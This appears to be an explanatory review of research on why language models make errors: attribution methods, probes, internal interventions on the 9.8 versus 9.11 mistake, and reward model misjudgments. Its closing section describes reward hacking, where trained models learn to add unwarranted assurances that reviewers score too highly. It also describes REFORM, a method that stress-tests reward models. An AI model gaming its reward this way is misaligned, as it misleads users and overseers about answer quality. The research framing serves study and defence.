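| Failure event | The model answers 5,679,006 instead of 679,011 |
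| Taxonomy category | Computation error |
| Latent failure mode | The model shifts one of the numbers by a digit |
| Intervention | Let the model run a program that adds the numbers |

The latent failure mode is the underlying pattern that makes such failures recur. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use categories as a stand-in, but Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that no one has measured how well the categories represent it. The number of categories depends on how finely researchers sort the failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) derived 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures by agents, and one broad category, "instruction violation", contained 107 distinct groups.

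An intervention can prevent an error without revealing its cause. ErrorAtlas puts errors in arithmetic, unit conversion and counting in separate categories, but running a program can prevent all three because it replaces the model's own calculation, whatever was wrong with it.

A single category, such as addition errors, can include different kinds of mistake. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Sometimes a model misaligned the two numbers, as in the table. Other times it carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Together, these two patterns explained 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those by GPT-5 and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

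These patterns seem to have different causes. GPT-5, which mostly misaligned numbers, reads digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. The carrying errors looked more like independent random slips. If a model makes such a slip with probability p at each of n borderline columns, it gets them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Grouping digits differently might therefore reduce misalignment without doing much for carrying. Multiplication may involve another mechanism. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that when small Qwen models got one of the last digits of a product wrong, they usually still got its parity (odd or even) right.

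More specific labels can also leave part of a mistake unexplained. In one ErrorMap example, a model counted the regions into which nine planes divide space and got 166 instead of 48. The analyst concluded that the model had used the formula for the largest possible number of regions, which doesn't apply to these planes. But for nine planes that formula gives 1 + 9 + 36 + 84, or 130, so the model must also have misremembered the formula or miscalculated.

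When a model gives a wrong answer, the correct one may sometimes still be present inside it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to read a model's internal activity while it added three-digit numbers. The classifiers could recover the correct sum even when the model gave a wrong one. This doesn't prove that the model worked out the sum and then failed to use it, but we can't rule that out from the text of a wrong answer.

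## Can attribution show why a language model chose a wrong answer?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so many mistakes begin at a particular token. In one test that Tan and colleagues analyzed, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare and banned commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. If the model had written "and" instead of the comma, it could still have answered correctly.

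We can't tell from the text whether the model ignored the ban or gave it some weight, but less than the usual punctuation. Contrastive attribution addresses this by scoring how much each word in the prompt and the answer so far pushed the model toward the comma rather than "and".

### From a wrong token to a score difference

Before writing each token, a language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more likely the model is to write that token. Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two logits:

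Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(alternative) = h · (w_wrong − w_alternative)

Here h is the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces at the current position. Each w is a list of weights that turns h into the logit of one token. The wrong token is e^Δℓ times as likely as the alternative, so a logit difference of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose the comma has a logit of 14.0 and "and" has 12.5. The answer so far contributes 9.0 to the comma and 7.0 to "and". The ban on commas contributes −0.5 to the comma and nothing to "and", and everything else contributes 5.5 to each. The 5.5 cancels in the difference, so the comma's lead of 1.5 consists of +2.0 from the answer so far and −0.5 from the ban. The ban did lower the comma's logit, but not by enough to change the model's choice.

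Yin and Neubig asked this kind of question about language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which explains little beyond the grammar. If we ask instead why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the effect of the grammar cancels out because it supports both words equally.

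### How relevance propagation divides the difference

Tan and colleagues divide Δℓ among the input tokens with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which works backward through the model from the output. Each unit's share of Δℓ is called its relevance. LRP divides this relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to its activity, they receive 2 and 1. If no relevance is lost, the scores of the input tokens add up to Δℓ. Positive scores favor the wrong token and negative scores favor the alternative.

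For a network that only adds up weighted inputs, these scores equal the change in output from removing each input. But nearly all language models are transformers, whose *attention* layers also multiply information from earlier tokens by weights that set how much the model draws on each one. When the model multiplies two quantities, AttnLRP, the variant used here, splits the relevance equally between them.

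*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scores then depend on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. The output is 24 both times, and setting any one input to zero reduces it by 24. The team also tested CP-LRP, an older variant that treats the attention weights as fixed. On BERT, an early language model from Google, CP-LRP's scores matched the effect of removing tokens better than AttnLRP's did.

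The scores also don't always add up to the model's output. In vision transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP retained 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% for CP-LRP. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that AttnLRP doesn't strictly conserve relevance, but they chose it because its scores had reflected models' behavior more faithfully in earlier tests.

The method takes little compute. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers can compute the scores by multiplying each value by the output's gradient with respect to it. They only have to modify how the gradient passes through some of the nonlinear parts. One backward pass through the model then gives the relevance of every hidden state.

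### Attribution graphs

Scores for the input tokens show which words mattered, but not how they influenced the output. An *attribution graph* traces that influence through the model for a single prediction. In the version that Tan and colleagues use, each node is one token's hidden state at one layer, and each arrow records how much relevance passes between two nodes. To make the graph readable, they keep only the strongest arrows between layers, enough to account for 85% of the relevance, and remove every node with no path to the final prediction.

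In one example, the graph added information. A prompt asked for two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request but then wrote "First" where it should have opened the first pair of brackets. The Δℓ was 5.25, which made "First" about 190 times as likely as the brackets. In the prompt, "First" comes right after the request, so the model probably kept copying.

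The word "First" in the prompt had a large input score in favor of the error, and the brackets had a large score against it. In the graph, the evidence for the brackets roughly doubled at layer 16 and overtook the evidence for "First", but in later layers "First" added more to the final position than the brackets did. The graph therefore shows where the wrong token gained its lead, but not why the later layers favored copying.

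### Which failures the method could handle

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures by Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, which are tiny compared with the leading models.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Math problems | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

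To find the first wrong token, they asked four language models to propose one and had people check the cases where at least two agreed. At least two models picked the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens at most three positions apart in 87% to 89%. These ranges exclude GAIA2, for which they give no figures. They then looked for a replacement token that led to a correct answer. They first tried the model's own ten highest-ranked tokens, then those of a larger model, and chose one by hand if neither list had a good candidate. They also required Δℓ to exceed 1, because smaller differences can come from rounding.

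The percentages imply about 196 usable cases, or 21% of the failures. The exact number is unclear because, for the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, the percentages imply about 145 cases, but the team's statistical analysis of the graphs gives a total of 57.

On IFEval and GAIA2, the team excluded about two thirds of the failures because no single alternative token restored a correct answer. The results therefore cover only mistakes that one different token could have prevented. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong attempts at hard math problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had the model continue each attempt many times from various points. In more than half of the attempts, it almost never reached the right answer from any point, including the start. In those cases, asking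 why the model preferred one token to another is unlikely to explain much, because it probably couldn't have solved the problem anyway.

### Neglected words and unexplained arithmetic

On every benchmark except MATH, the input scores alone suggested an explanation for most of the usable failures. The main pattern was too little weight on relevant words. In the itinerary example, the word "commas" in the prompt had no negative score in Qwen3-0.6B, so the ban didn't count against the comma. In Qwen3-4B, which handled the case correctly, the score was clearly negative. In a set of 20 IFEval failures, 14 showed only this pattern, one showed too much weight on irrelevant words, and five showed both.

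Many of the math errors remained unexplained, even with a graph. In one case, the model had written 1.4 as the start of its estimate for 1.0175²⁰, which is about 1.415, and chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The team's graphs treat each hidden state as a single node, so they can't show a calculation inside it. In another math case, nearly all the relevance came from a content-free marker at the start of the text, and hardly any came from the reasoning the model had written.

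Two of the researchers read the scores to judge whether attribution explained each failure, and they often disagreed at first. They agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases. Some disagreement is to be expected, because calling a word underweighted requires an idea of how much it should have counted.

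A masking test gives firmer evidence. For each of 60 failures, the team hid the highest-scoring input tokens one at a time until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. The scores therefore identify influential words, although the team doesn't report how many randomly chosen tokens it would have taken. The test also didn't require the model's new choice to be correct.

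Masking also tests the wrong thing if the main problem is neglect, meaning that a word that should have made the error less likely failed to do so. Masking only removes the words that made the error more likely. One could test for neglect by strengthening the model's internal representation of the ban on commas and checking whether the comma disappears.

### Did larger models improve for the right reasons?

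Tan and colleagues also ran Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the IFEval prompts that the smallest model had failed. The larger models corrected most of the failures. Total relevance became more negative with model size, and the score of the instruction itself went from zero or slightly positive to clearly negative. When a larger model still made the mistake, its scores looked much like those of the smallest model. The team concludes that scaling brings genuine improvements, not just better use of spurious cues.

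Much of this pattern follows from the definitions. The scores roughly add up to Δℓ, which is positive when the wrong token has the higher logit and negative when the alternative does. A model that corrects the mistake should therefore have a negative total, regardless of how it computes the answer. In an appendix, the team describes the shift in the total as reflecting the corrected logit difference.

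The total isn't enough, as the following invented scores show. Suppose a larger model has learned to write fewer commas whenever a prompt mentions Shakespeare.

| Part of the text | Small model, wrong | Larger model, follows the ban | Larger model, uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on commas | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Rest of the request | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Answer so far | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
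| Total | +2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Both larger models avoid the comma and have the same total relevance, so only how it is divided among the parts can distinguish them. In the real data, the instruction's relevance did become negative, which supports the team's conclusion. But the relevance of the rest of the request and the answer so far also became more negative, and the reason is unclear. Those parts might contain spurious cues. They might also have helped the model look up the instruction, since AttnLRP gives part of the relevance to whatever sets the attention weights.

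The choice of cases also favored the larger models. The smallest model had failed on all of them, so almost any other model would have done better. When the smallest model's top ten tokens included no good alternative, the team used one that the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked highly, which biased the comparison toward that model. The team's study of Olmo-3-7B-Think, another open model, has a similar problem, because it selected failures from an early stage of training and then found that the wrong tokens' lead shrank as training continued.

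A more direct test would be to remove the ban and run the larger model again. If it still avoided commas, it probably hadn't been following the instruction.

### How graphs of correct and incorrect steps differ

The graphs above all come from failures. In the 23 cases where the input scores weren't enough, the largest shifts in relevance tended to occur in the last third of the layers. But without graphs of correct choices, we can't tell whether this pattern is related to errors or is simply how the model makes decisions.

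Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They had the model solve problems step by step and built a graph for each step, with nodes that include individual features.

To get these features, they trained a *transcoder* for each layer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the layer's MLP, which processes each token separately, instead of reconstructing its own input. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active at a time. The team replaced the MLPs with these transcoders and traced influence backward from the output through the active features.

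Researchers can trace contributions because they hold the attention weights, and some other nonlinear parts, fixed at their values on that input. The remaining computation is linear, so the contributions add up. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the usual procedure also adds back whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The substitute model then behaves exactly like the original, but only on that input.

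Zhao and colleagues used logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For the expressions, they kept a step only if a program and a larger language model agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model and reviewed some of its labels by hand. They discarded everything after the first wrong step.

They then summarized each graph with numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they were active, how densely they were connected and how short the route was from a prompt token to the output. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

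### How well the classifier works and transfers

The table shows the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Tested on | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best method without graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 65.2% | 58.8% |
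| Arithmetic | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% | 62.6% |

When tested on the kind of task it was trained on, the graph-based classifier always beat the methods that didn't use graphs. Some of these methods were *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's hidden states, and they scored only 53% to 56%. The probes may have been weak competitors, because on two of the three tasks the best one read the input tokens before the first layer had processed them.

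Even an AUROC of 92.5% leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, or about 120 in 10,000. To catch 95% of those errors, the classifier would also have to flag about 3,660 correct steps, so about 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. The one trained on GSM8K did worse than guessing on logic and barely better than guessing on arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors on different tasks produce different patterns in the graph. Training on all three tasks worked fairly well, but checking a new kind of reasoning would probably require labeled errors from it.

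Much of the signal seems to lie in the features themselves, and the connections in the graph mattered less. On arithmetic, removing all the numbers about how the nodes were connected lowered the AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the numbers about how active and influential the features were lowered it to 88.3%.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also compares graphs of right and wrong answers. The researchers asked a Llama model questions that required combining facts from several retrieved passages. For each of three datasets, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. The graphs of wrong answers had shorter paths and fewer connections, and more of the influence went through a single node. Wrong answers also relied more on early layers and less on middle ones. The researchers interpret this as the model matching the surface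 wording of a passage without integrating its content.

However, the right and wrong answers came from different questions. A question that requires more steps could be harder and also produce a different graph, even when the model answers correctly. Comparing good and bad responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

### Two arithmetic errors that changing one feature corrected

To test whether the differences in the graphs were causal, Zhao and colleagues changed individual features in two examples. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7, and got 105 instead of 147.

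The classifier flagged the multiplication step. The team traced it to a very active feature associated with multiplication in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue from just before the error, it added 14 and 7, then went on to reach 147.

The other example was the expression −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model correctly calculated 41 for the part in brackets but then subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. The team strengthened a multiplication feature just before that step, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead.

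These experiments show that the features influenced what the model did next, but they explain less about why it went wrong. We would expect a multiplication feature to be active in the last layer whenever a model is about to multiply, so finding one there doesn't explain why the model ignored the brackets. The team presents the two cases as a proof of concept and doesn't report how often such repairs work.

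### Detecting an error without explaining it

A classifier can detect errors from any signal that correlates with them, even one that plays no part in causing them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B at the end of its solutions to math problems. The probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 95%. After only the first step of a solution, it scored 79%, compared with 59% for a classifier that used only the text of that step.

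The team then tried to use this signal to correct the errors. Removing the probe's error direction from the model's activity raised accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, and removing it more aggressively lowered accuracy. Mixing in hidden states from a correct solution at equal strength reduced accuracy from 65% to zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause them.

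That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because mixing hidden states from two solutions is a crude intervention that could disrupt any model. But the results show that a probe can be accurate without showing how to fix the error. The early signal may partly reflect how hard the problem is, which a model could represent before it makes any mistake. Difficulty can't fully explain the signal, though, because when the model solved the same problem several times, the probe gave its wrong solutions an average error score of 0.48 and its correct ones 0.28.

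Knowing that a solution is wrong also doesn't tell us where it went wrong. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, tested four detectors on small models' solutions, in which experts had marked the first wrong step. Each detector's score combines how often it flags no steps in a correct solution with how often the first step it flags in a wrong solution is the true first error. A perfect detector would score 1, and the four scored between 0.18 and 0.33.

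Adding measures of each attention connection's strength relative to its neighbors raised all four scores, the best to 0.35. Kim and colleagues suspect that a relatively weak connection can act as a bottleneck, but they stress that relative strength alone doesn't establish a bottleneck or an error. The measure therefore helps detect errors but doesn't yet explain them.

Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step in a solution after which the model could hardly ever recover. This step usually came late, so they compared their probes with a rule that always picks a late step based only on the solution's length. No single probe did better than this rule. A probe trained specifically to find the step did worse than the rule in all ten runs with the 4-billion-parameter model.

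They also found that two probes can rate the same hidden states in opposite ways. They compared wrong solutions from which the model could no longer recover with wrong solutions from which it still could. One probe usually rated the unrecoverable solutions as more likely to be correct, and the other usually rated them as less likely. The team used different labels and training methods for the two probes, so the ratings at least partly reflected the probes' training rather than the model.

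## If changing a model's internals corrects a mistake, has the mistake been explained?

If changing part of a model corrects its answer, then that part can affect the answer. To explain the mistake, researchers also need to know what the part normally does and why that leads to this particular wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues, for example, corrected an arithmetic error by switching off a multiplication feature, but that didn't explain why the model had ignored the brackets.

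A well-known error from 2024 shows the difference between correcting a mistake and explaining it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Zhao and colleagues studied, often answers "9.11" when asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" Researchers have corrected this error in two ways, each time giving a different explanation for it.

### Silencing neurons for Bible verses

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools that use AI to describe what happens inside other AI models. One of its first tools, Monitor, has a database of descriptions of Llama's neurons. It shows which neurons were involved in an answer and groups those with related descriptions. Users can then strengthen or weaken a group by describing it in words.

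Meng, Huang and colleagues used the 9.8 and 9.11 error as a case study in *Monitor* (2024), the lab's report on the tool. The tool linked the error to neurons for Bible verses and for dates, including the September 11 attacks. 9.11 comes after 9.8 both as a verse number and as a date.

The team then tested 1,280 comparisons. The unmodified model got 55% right, not much better than guessing. Silencing 500 neurons associated with Bible verses raised this to 76%, while silencing random neurons gave 54% to 57%, so the improvement depended on which neurons the team silenced. But the model still got 24% of the comparisons wrong, and the average doesn't show whether silencing also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

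The team offered more than one explanation for this result. The neurons may lead the model to treat the numbers as Bible verses and so put 9.11 after 9.8. Or they may just be a distraction, and silencing them makes it easier for the rest of the model to compare the numbers. Testing the model on 9.8 and 9.75 could help distinguish these explanations, because September doesn't have 75 days and no book of the Bible has a verse 9:75. If the model treats the numbers as verses or dates, it should make fewer mistakes on such pairs.

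The team also warned about overfitting. A user who tries enough groups of neurons on a single prompt will probably find one that corrects the answer by chance. In a comment on Transluce's founding letter, a reader described asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The reader found active neurons for currencies and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" stands for rupees, and suppressing them led Llama to answer two, which is correct. The rupee explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a single question.

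### Replacing the attention output at layer 10

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same model's answer depends on the format of the prompt. When the question was followed by "Answer:", the model correctly chose 9.8. When the question was placed between "Q:" and "A:", the model chose 9.11. The model's official chat format also produced the error.

Sandoval recorded the model's internal activity in the format that worked and inserted it into a run in the question-and-answer format. Replacing the activity of whole layers produced gibberish. Replacing only layer 10's attention output gave the correct answer, while doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not. Inserting the attention output from the failing format into the working one made the model choose 9.11. This reverse test is the strongest evidence in the paper because it shows that the inserted activity can cause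 the error as well as remove it.

Within this layer, 32 units called *attention heads* work in parallel. Sandoval makes the much bolder claim that any eight of the even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, that seven were never enough, and that the odd-numbered heads never worked. This would be surprising, because the numbering is arbitrary and nothing in the model's design distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones.

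### One question asked a thousand times

The paper reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. However, Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, where it always outputs the highest-scoring token. Repeating the same question should therefore give the same answer, so 1,000 repetitions provide little more evidence than one. The confidence interval doesn't measure how often the repair would work on other numbers.

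For that, the relevant sample is the five pairs of numbers that Sandoval tested.

| Pair | "Answer:" format | Question-and-answer format | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Corrected |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Not corrected |

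The model made the error on two pairs, and the repair worked on one of them. Yet the paper reports this as success on four of five pairs, or 80%.

Other details conflict too. The paper gives an error rate of 95% for the chat format in one place and 100% in another, though 95% is hard to explain if the runs were deterministic. An appendix lists the question-and-answer format as the one that works. The repair needs all 32 heads according to the introduction but only eight according to a later section. Sandoval also claims to have tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That would take about 6.6 million runs, or more than 360 per second for the five hours of computing the paper reports. The basic finding, that attention at layer 10 can switch the answer on one question, may well be right, but the claims about even and odd heads need an independent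 check.

### Digits, tokens and sizes

To explain why the model struggles with such numbers, Sandoval draws on *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024). Levy and Geva noticed that when Llama 3 8B added several numbers, its wrong answers often differed from the right one in a single digit. An answer of 633 instead of 833, for example, is off by 200 but has only one wrong digit.

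Levy and Geva then trained probes on the model's hidden states. For each digit, a probe learned to place the values 0 to 9 around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Together, the probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time, while a similar probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. To test whether the model uses these digits, they changed one digit inside the model by five, for example to turn 375 into 325, and checked what number it wrote. It wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The digits therefore influence the output, but the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

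These experiments covered only whole numbers. Representing digits separately also doesn't explain the error by itself, because a model that compared 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit would find that 8 is larger than 1 and answer correctly. It would make the error only if it treated the 11 as a single number. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this kind of error to tokenization, since a model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11" and may compare only the last tokens. But the question has the same wording in both of Sandoval's formats, so tokenization of the numbers can't explain why the answer changes between them.

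There is also evidence that these models represent the size of a number. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55% of the time, but a probe could read the right answer from its hidden states 95% of the time. Other probes recovered the numbers' sizes, but too imprecisely to show which was larger when two numbers were within about 15% of each other. If the same is true of decimals, this representation wouldn't help much in comparing 9.8 with 9.11, because 9.8 is only about 8% larger.

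### Why both repairs can work

When several influences together produce a mistake, two different changes can each correct it. In the following invented example, positive numbers favor "9.11" and negative numbers favor "9.8".

| Influence | Failing format | Verse neurons silenced | Attention replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations with verses | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Prompt format | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
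| Comparison of the numbers | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Either repair alone makes the model answer 9.8. Adding the failing format's influence to a correct run would also bring back the error, as in Sandoval's reverse test. But neither repair changes the comparison or explains why its influence is so weak. If that influence had been −3.0, the model would have answered correctly despite the other two. Contrastive attribution could estimate the size of such influences in the real model.

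Attention at layer 10 could also affect how active the verse neurons are in later layers, in which case the two repairs act partly on the same process. Measuring those neurons' activity before and after the attention replacement would show whether this happens.

It is also unclear what the replacement attention output contributes. It comes from a run in which the model answered the same question correctly, so it could carry information about the format, a better comparison of the numbers, or the answer itself. Taking it from a different question in the working format would help distinguish these possibilities.

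A successful repair is weak evidence even about where in the model a behavior originates. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best distinguished true from false answers. Simple edits to these heads made a language model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads did little. But when the researchers used training to find the best edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing a single random head at a time, and five of the 24 heads they tested each matched the effect of training the whole model.

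This objection applies less to silencing, which only removes activity, than to inserting new activity, because a trained edit can add behavior that wasn't there before. Even so, Transluce's comparison with random neurons resembles the first test, in which the simple edits made the chosen heads look special.

An intervention can also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes earlier research in which inserted activity changed a model's behavior by triggering a dormant pathway that hadn't been responsible for the original behavior. For this reason, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should claim only that changing a component changed the output under the conditions they tested. Researchers need further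 evidence to claim that they have found the mechanism.

Failed repairs are just as hard to interpret. Sandoval steered eight neurons but failed to correct the answer, and concluded that the neurons behind the error are also necessary for comparing decimals correctly. But Sandoval may have steered too few neurons, or the wrong ones.

### What a stronger explanation must do

An explanation should predict which new questions the model will get wrong. In all five of Sandoval's pairs, the smaller number has the larger figure after the decimal point. For example, 3.25 is smaller than 3.4, but 25 is larger than 4. A model that ordered the numbers like verses, or compared those figures as whole numbers, would get all five pairs wrong. Llama got three right in the question-and-answer format, so these accounts need to explain how 9.8 and 9.11 differ from the pairs it got right.

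A repair based on the explanation should also leave correct answers intact. Making a model prefer the number with fewer decimal places would fix its comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 but break its comparison of 9.8 and 9.85. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that removing 20 neurons from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped it from abandoning its answers when a user challenged them, but also made it worse at correcting users' false claims.

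Good controls show whether an effect is specific to the components and the task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, identified five heads in GPT-2 that seemed important for copying a repeated word. On new examples, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. But removing one also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems by about 0.27. The difference between the tasks wasn't statistically significant, so although the heads clearly mattered, their effect may not be specific to copying.

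Huang also found that one natural way to program such an experiment deletes part of the layer's output after the model has mixed the heads together, instead of removing an individual head. None of the five heads that seemed most important with this method were among the five found with the correct one. Sandoval describes the replacement sometimes as attention output and sometimes as attention weights, so it isn't clear whether those experiments isolated individual heads.

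*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a more specific result. In 1,000 puzzle positions where two cells could each hold only one digit, the researchers removed the neurons associated with one of those cells. The logit of the right digit fell by 11.4 for that cell and rose by 0.66 for the other. Because both cells were in the same puzzle, general damage to the model can't explain the difference.

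Researchers who understand an error should also be able to produce it deliberately and predict the model's exact answer. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) came close to this for whole numbers in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers. The model represents each number's size along a separate direction, and an attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two representations are added. Some neurons then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later neurons combine the results.

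The team found that the model passes on the position of the larger number rather than the number itself. When they inserted activity from a comparison of 60 and 10 into a comparison of 3 and 10, the model answered 3 because it was in the same position as 60. They could also change the model's answer predictably by moving its activity within the plane formed by the two directions. Applying the same analysis to 9.8 and 9.11 in both of Sandoval's formats could show whether the model represents the decimals wrongly, compares them wrongly or loses the correct result later.

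## What do a reward model's wrong judgments reveal?

When a language model answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, it misleads the person who asked. A reward model's mistakes can spread to other models, because models trained on its scores may learn to produce whatever it scores too highly.

### Learning from pairs of responses

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one people preferred. The model gives each response a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

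P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that people prefer A is 82%. Training minimizes the average of −log P for the response that people preferred. For this pair, that loss is 0.20 if they preferred A and 1.70 if they preferred B. The formula doesn't represent why people preferred a response. If the preferred responses in the data are mostly longer, the model can reduce its loss by giving longer responses higher scores, even if people chose them for other reasons.

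Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained reward models on two datasets of human preferences about safety. The models scored the preferred response higher in 63% of test pairs in one dataset and 69% in the other. The remaining pairs count as errors, though some may have no clear right answer. In one pair from this data, for example, both responses give advice on attacking a financial institution.

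### Why training against the score finds errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 5% of the language model's responses include an assurance that the answer is reliable, and the reward model scores any response with this assurance above any response without it. If n is 16, the chance that at least one response includes the assurance is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, so about 56% of the selected responses will include it.

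Reinforcement learning goes further by repeatedly sampling responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely, so the assurance becomes more common with each round. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores for responses that people wouldn't rate so highly. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may be a poor predictor of reward hacking, because training can lead to responses that are rare in that set.

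### REFORM generates responses that the reward model misjudges

Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, runs a similar search deliberately. To find good responses with low scores, it uses a language model trained to write responses people prefer. At each step, it picks one of the five most likely next tokens that keeps the reward model's score low, while trying to keep the text readable. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that keep the score high.

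In one example, the prompt asked for help with a cyberattack, and REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and random capital letters. The reward model gave this refusal a score of −1.2. It gave a score of 2.1 to a response that described how to carry out the attack, although people had rejected that response.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and with an earlier method that asks a large language model to change named attributes of a response. Both alternatives found bad responses with high scores but did poorly at finding good responses with low scores. REFORM found both, which suggests that some errors are specific to one reward model and hard to guess from outside it.

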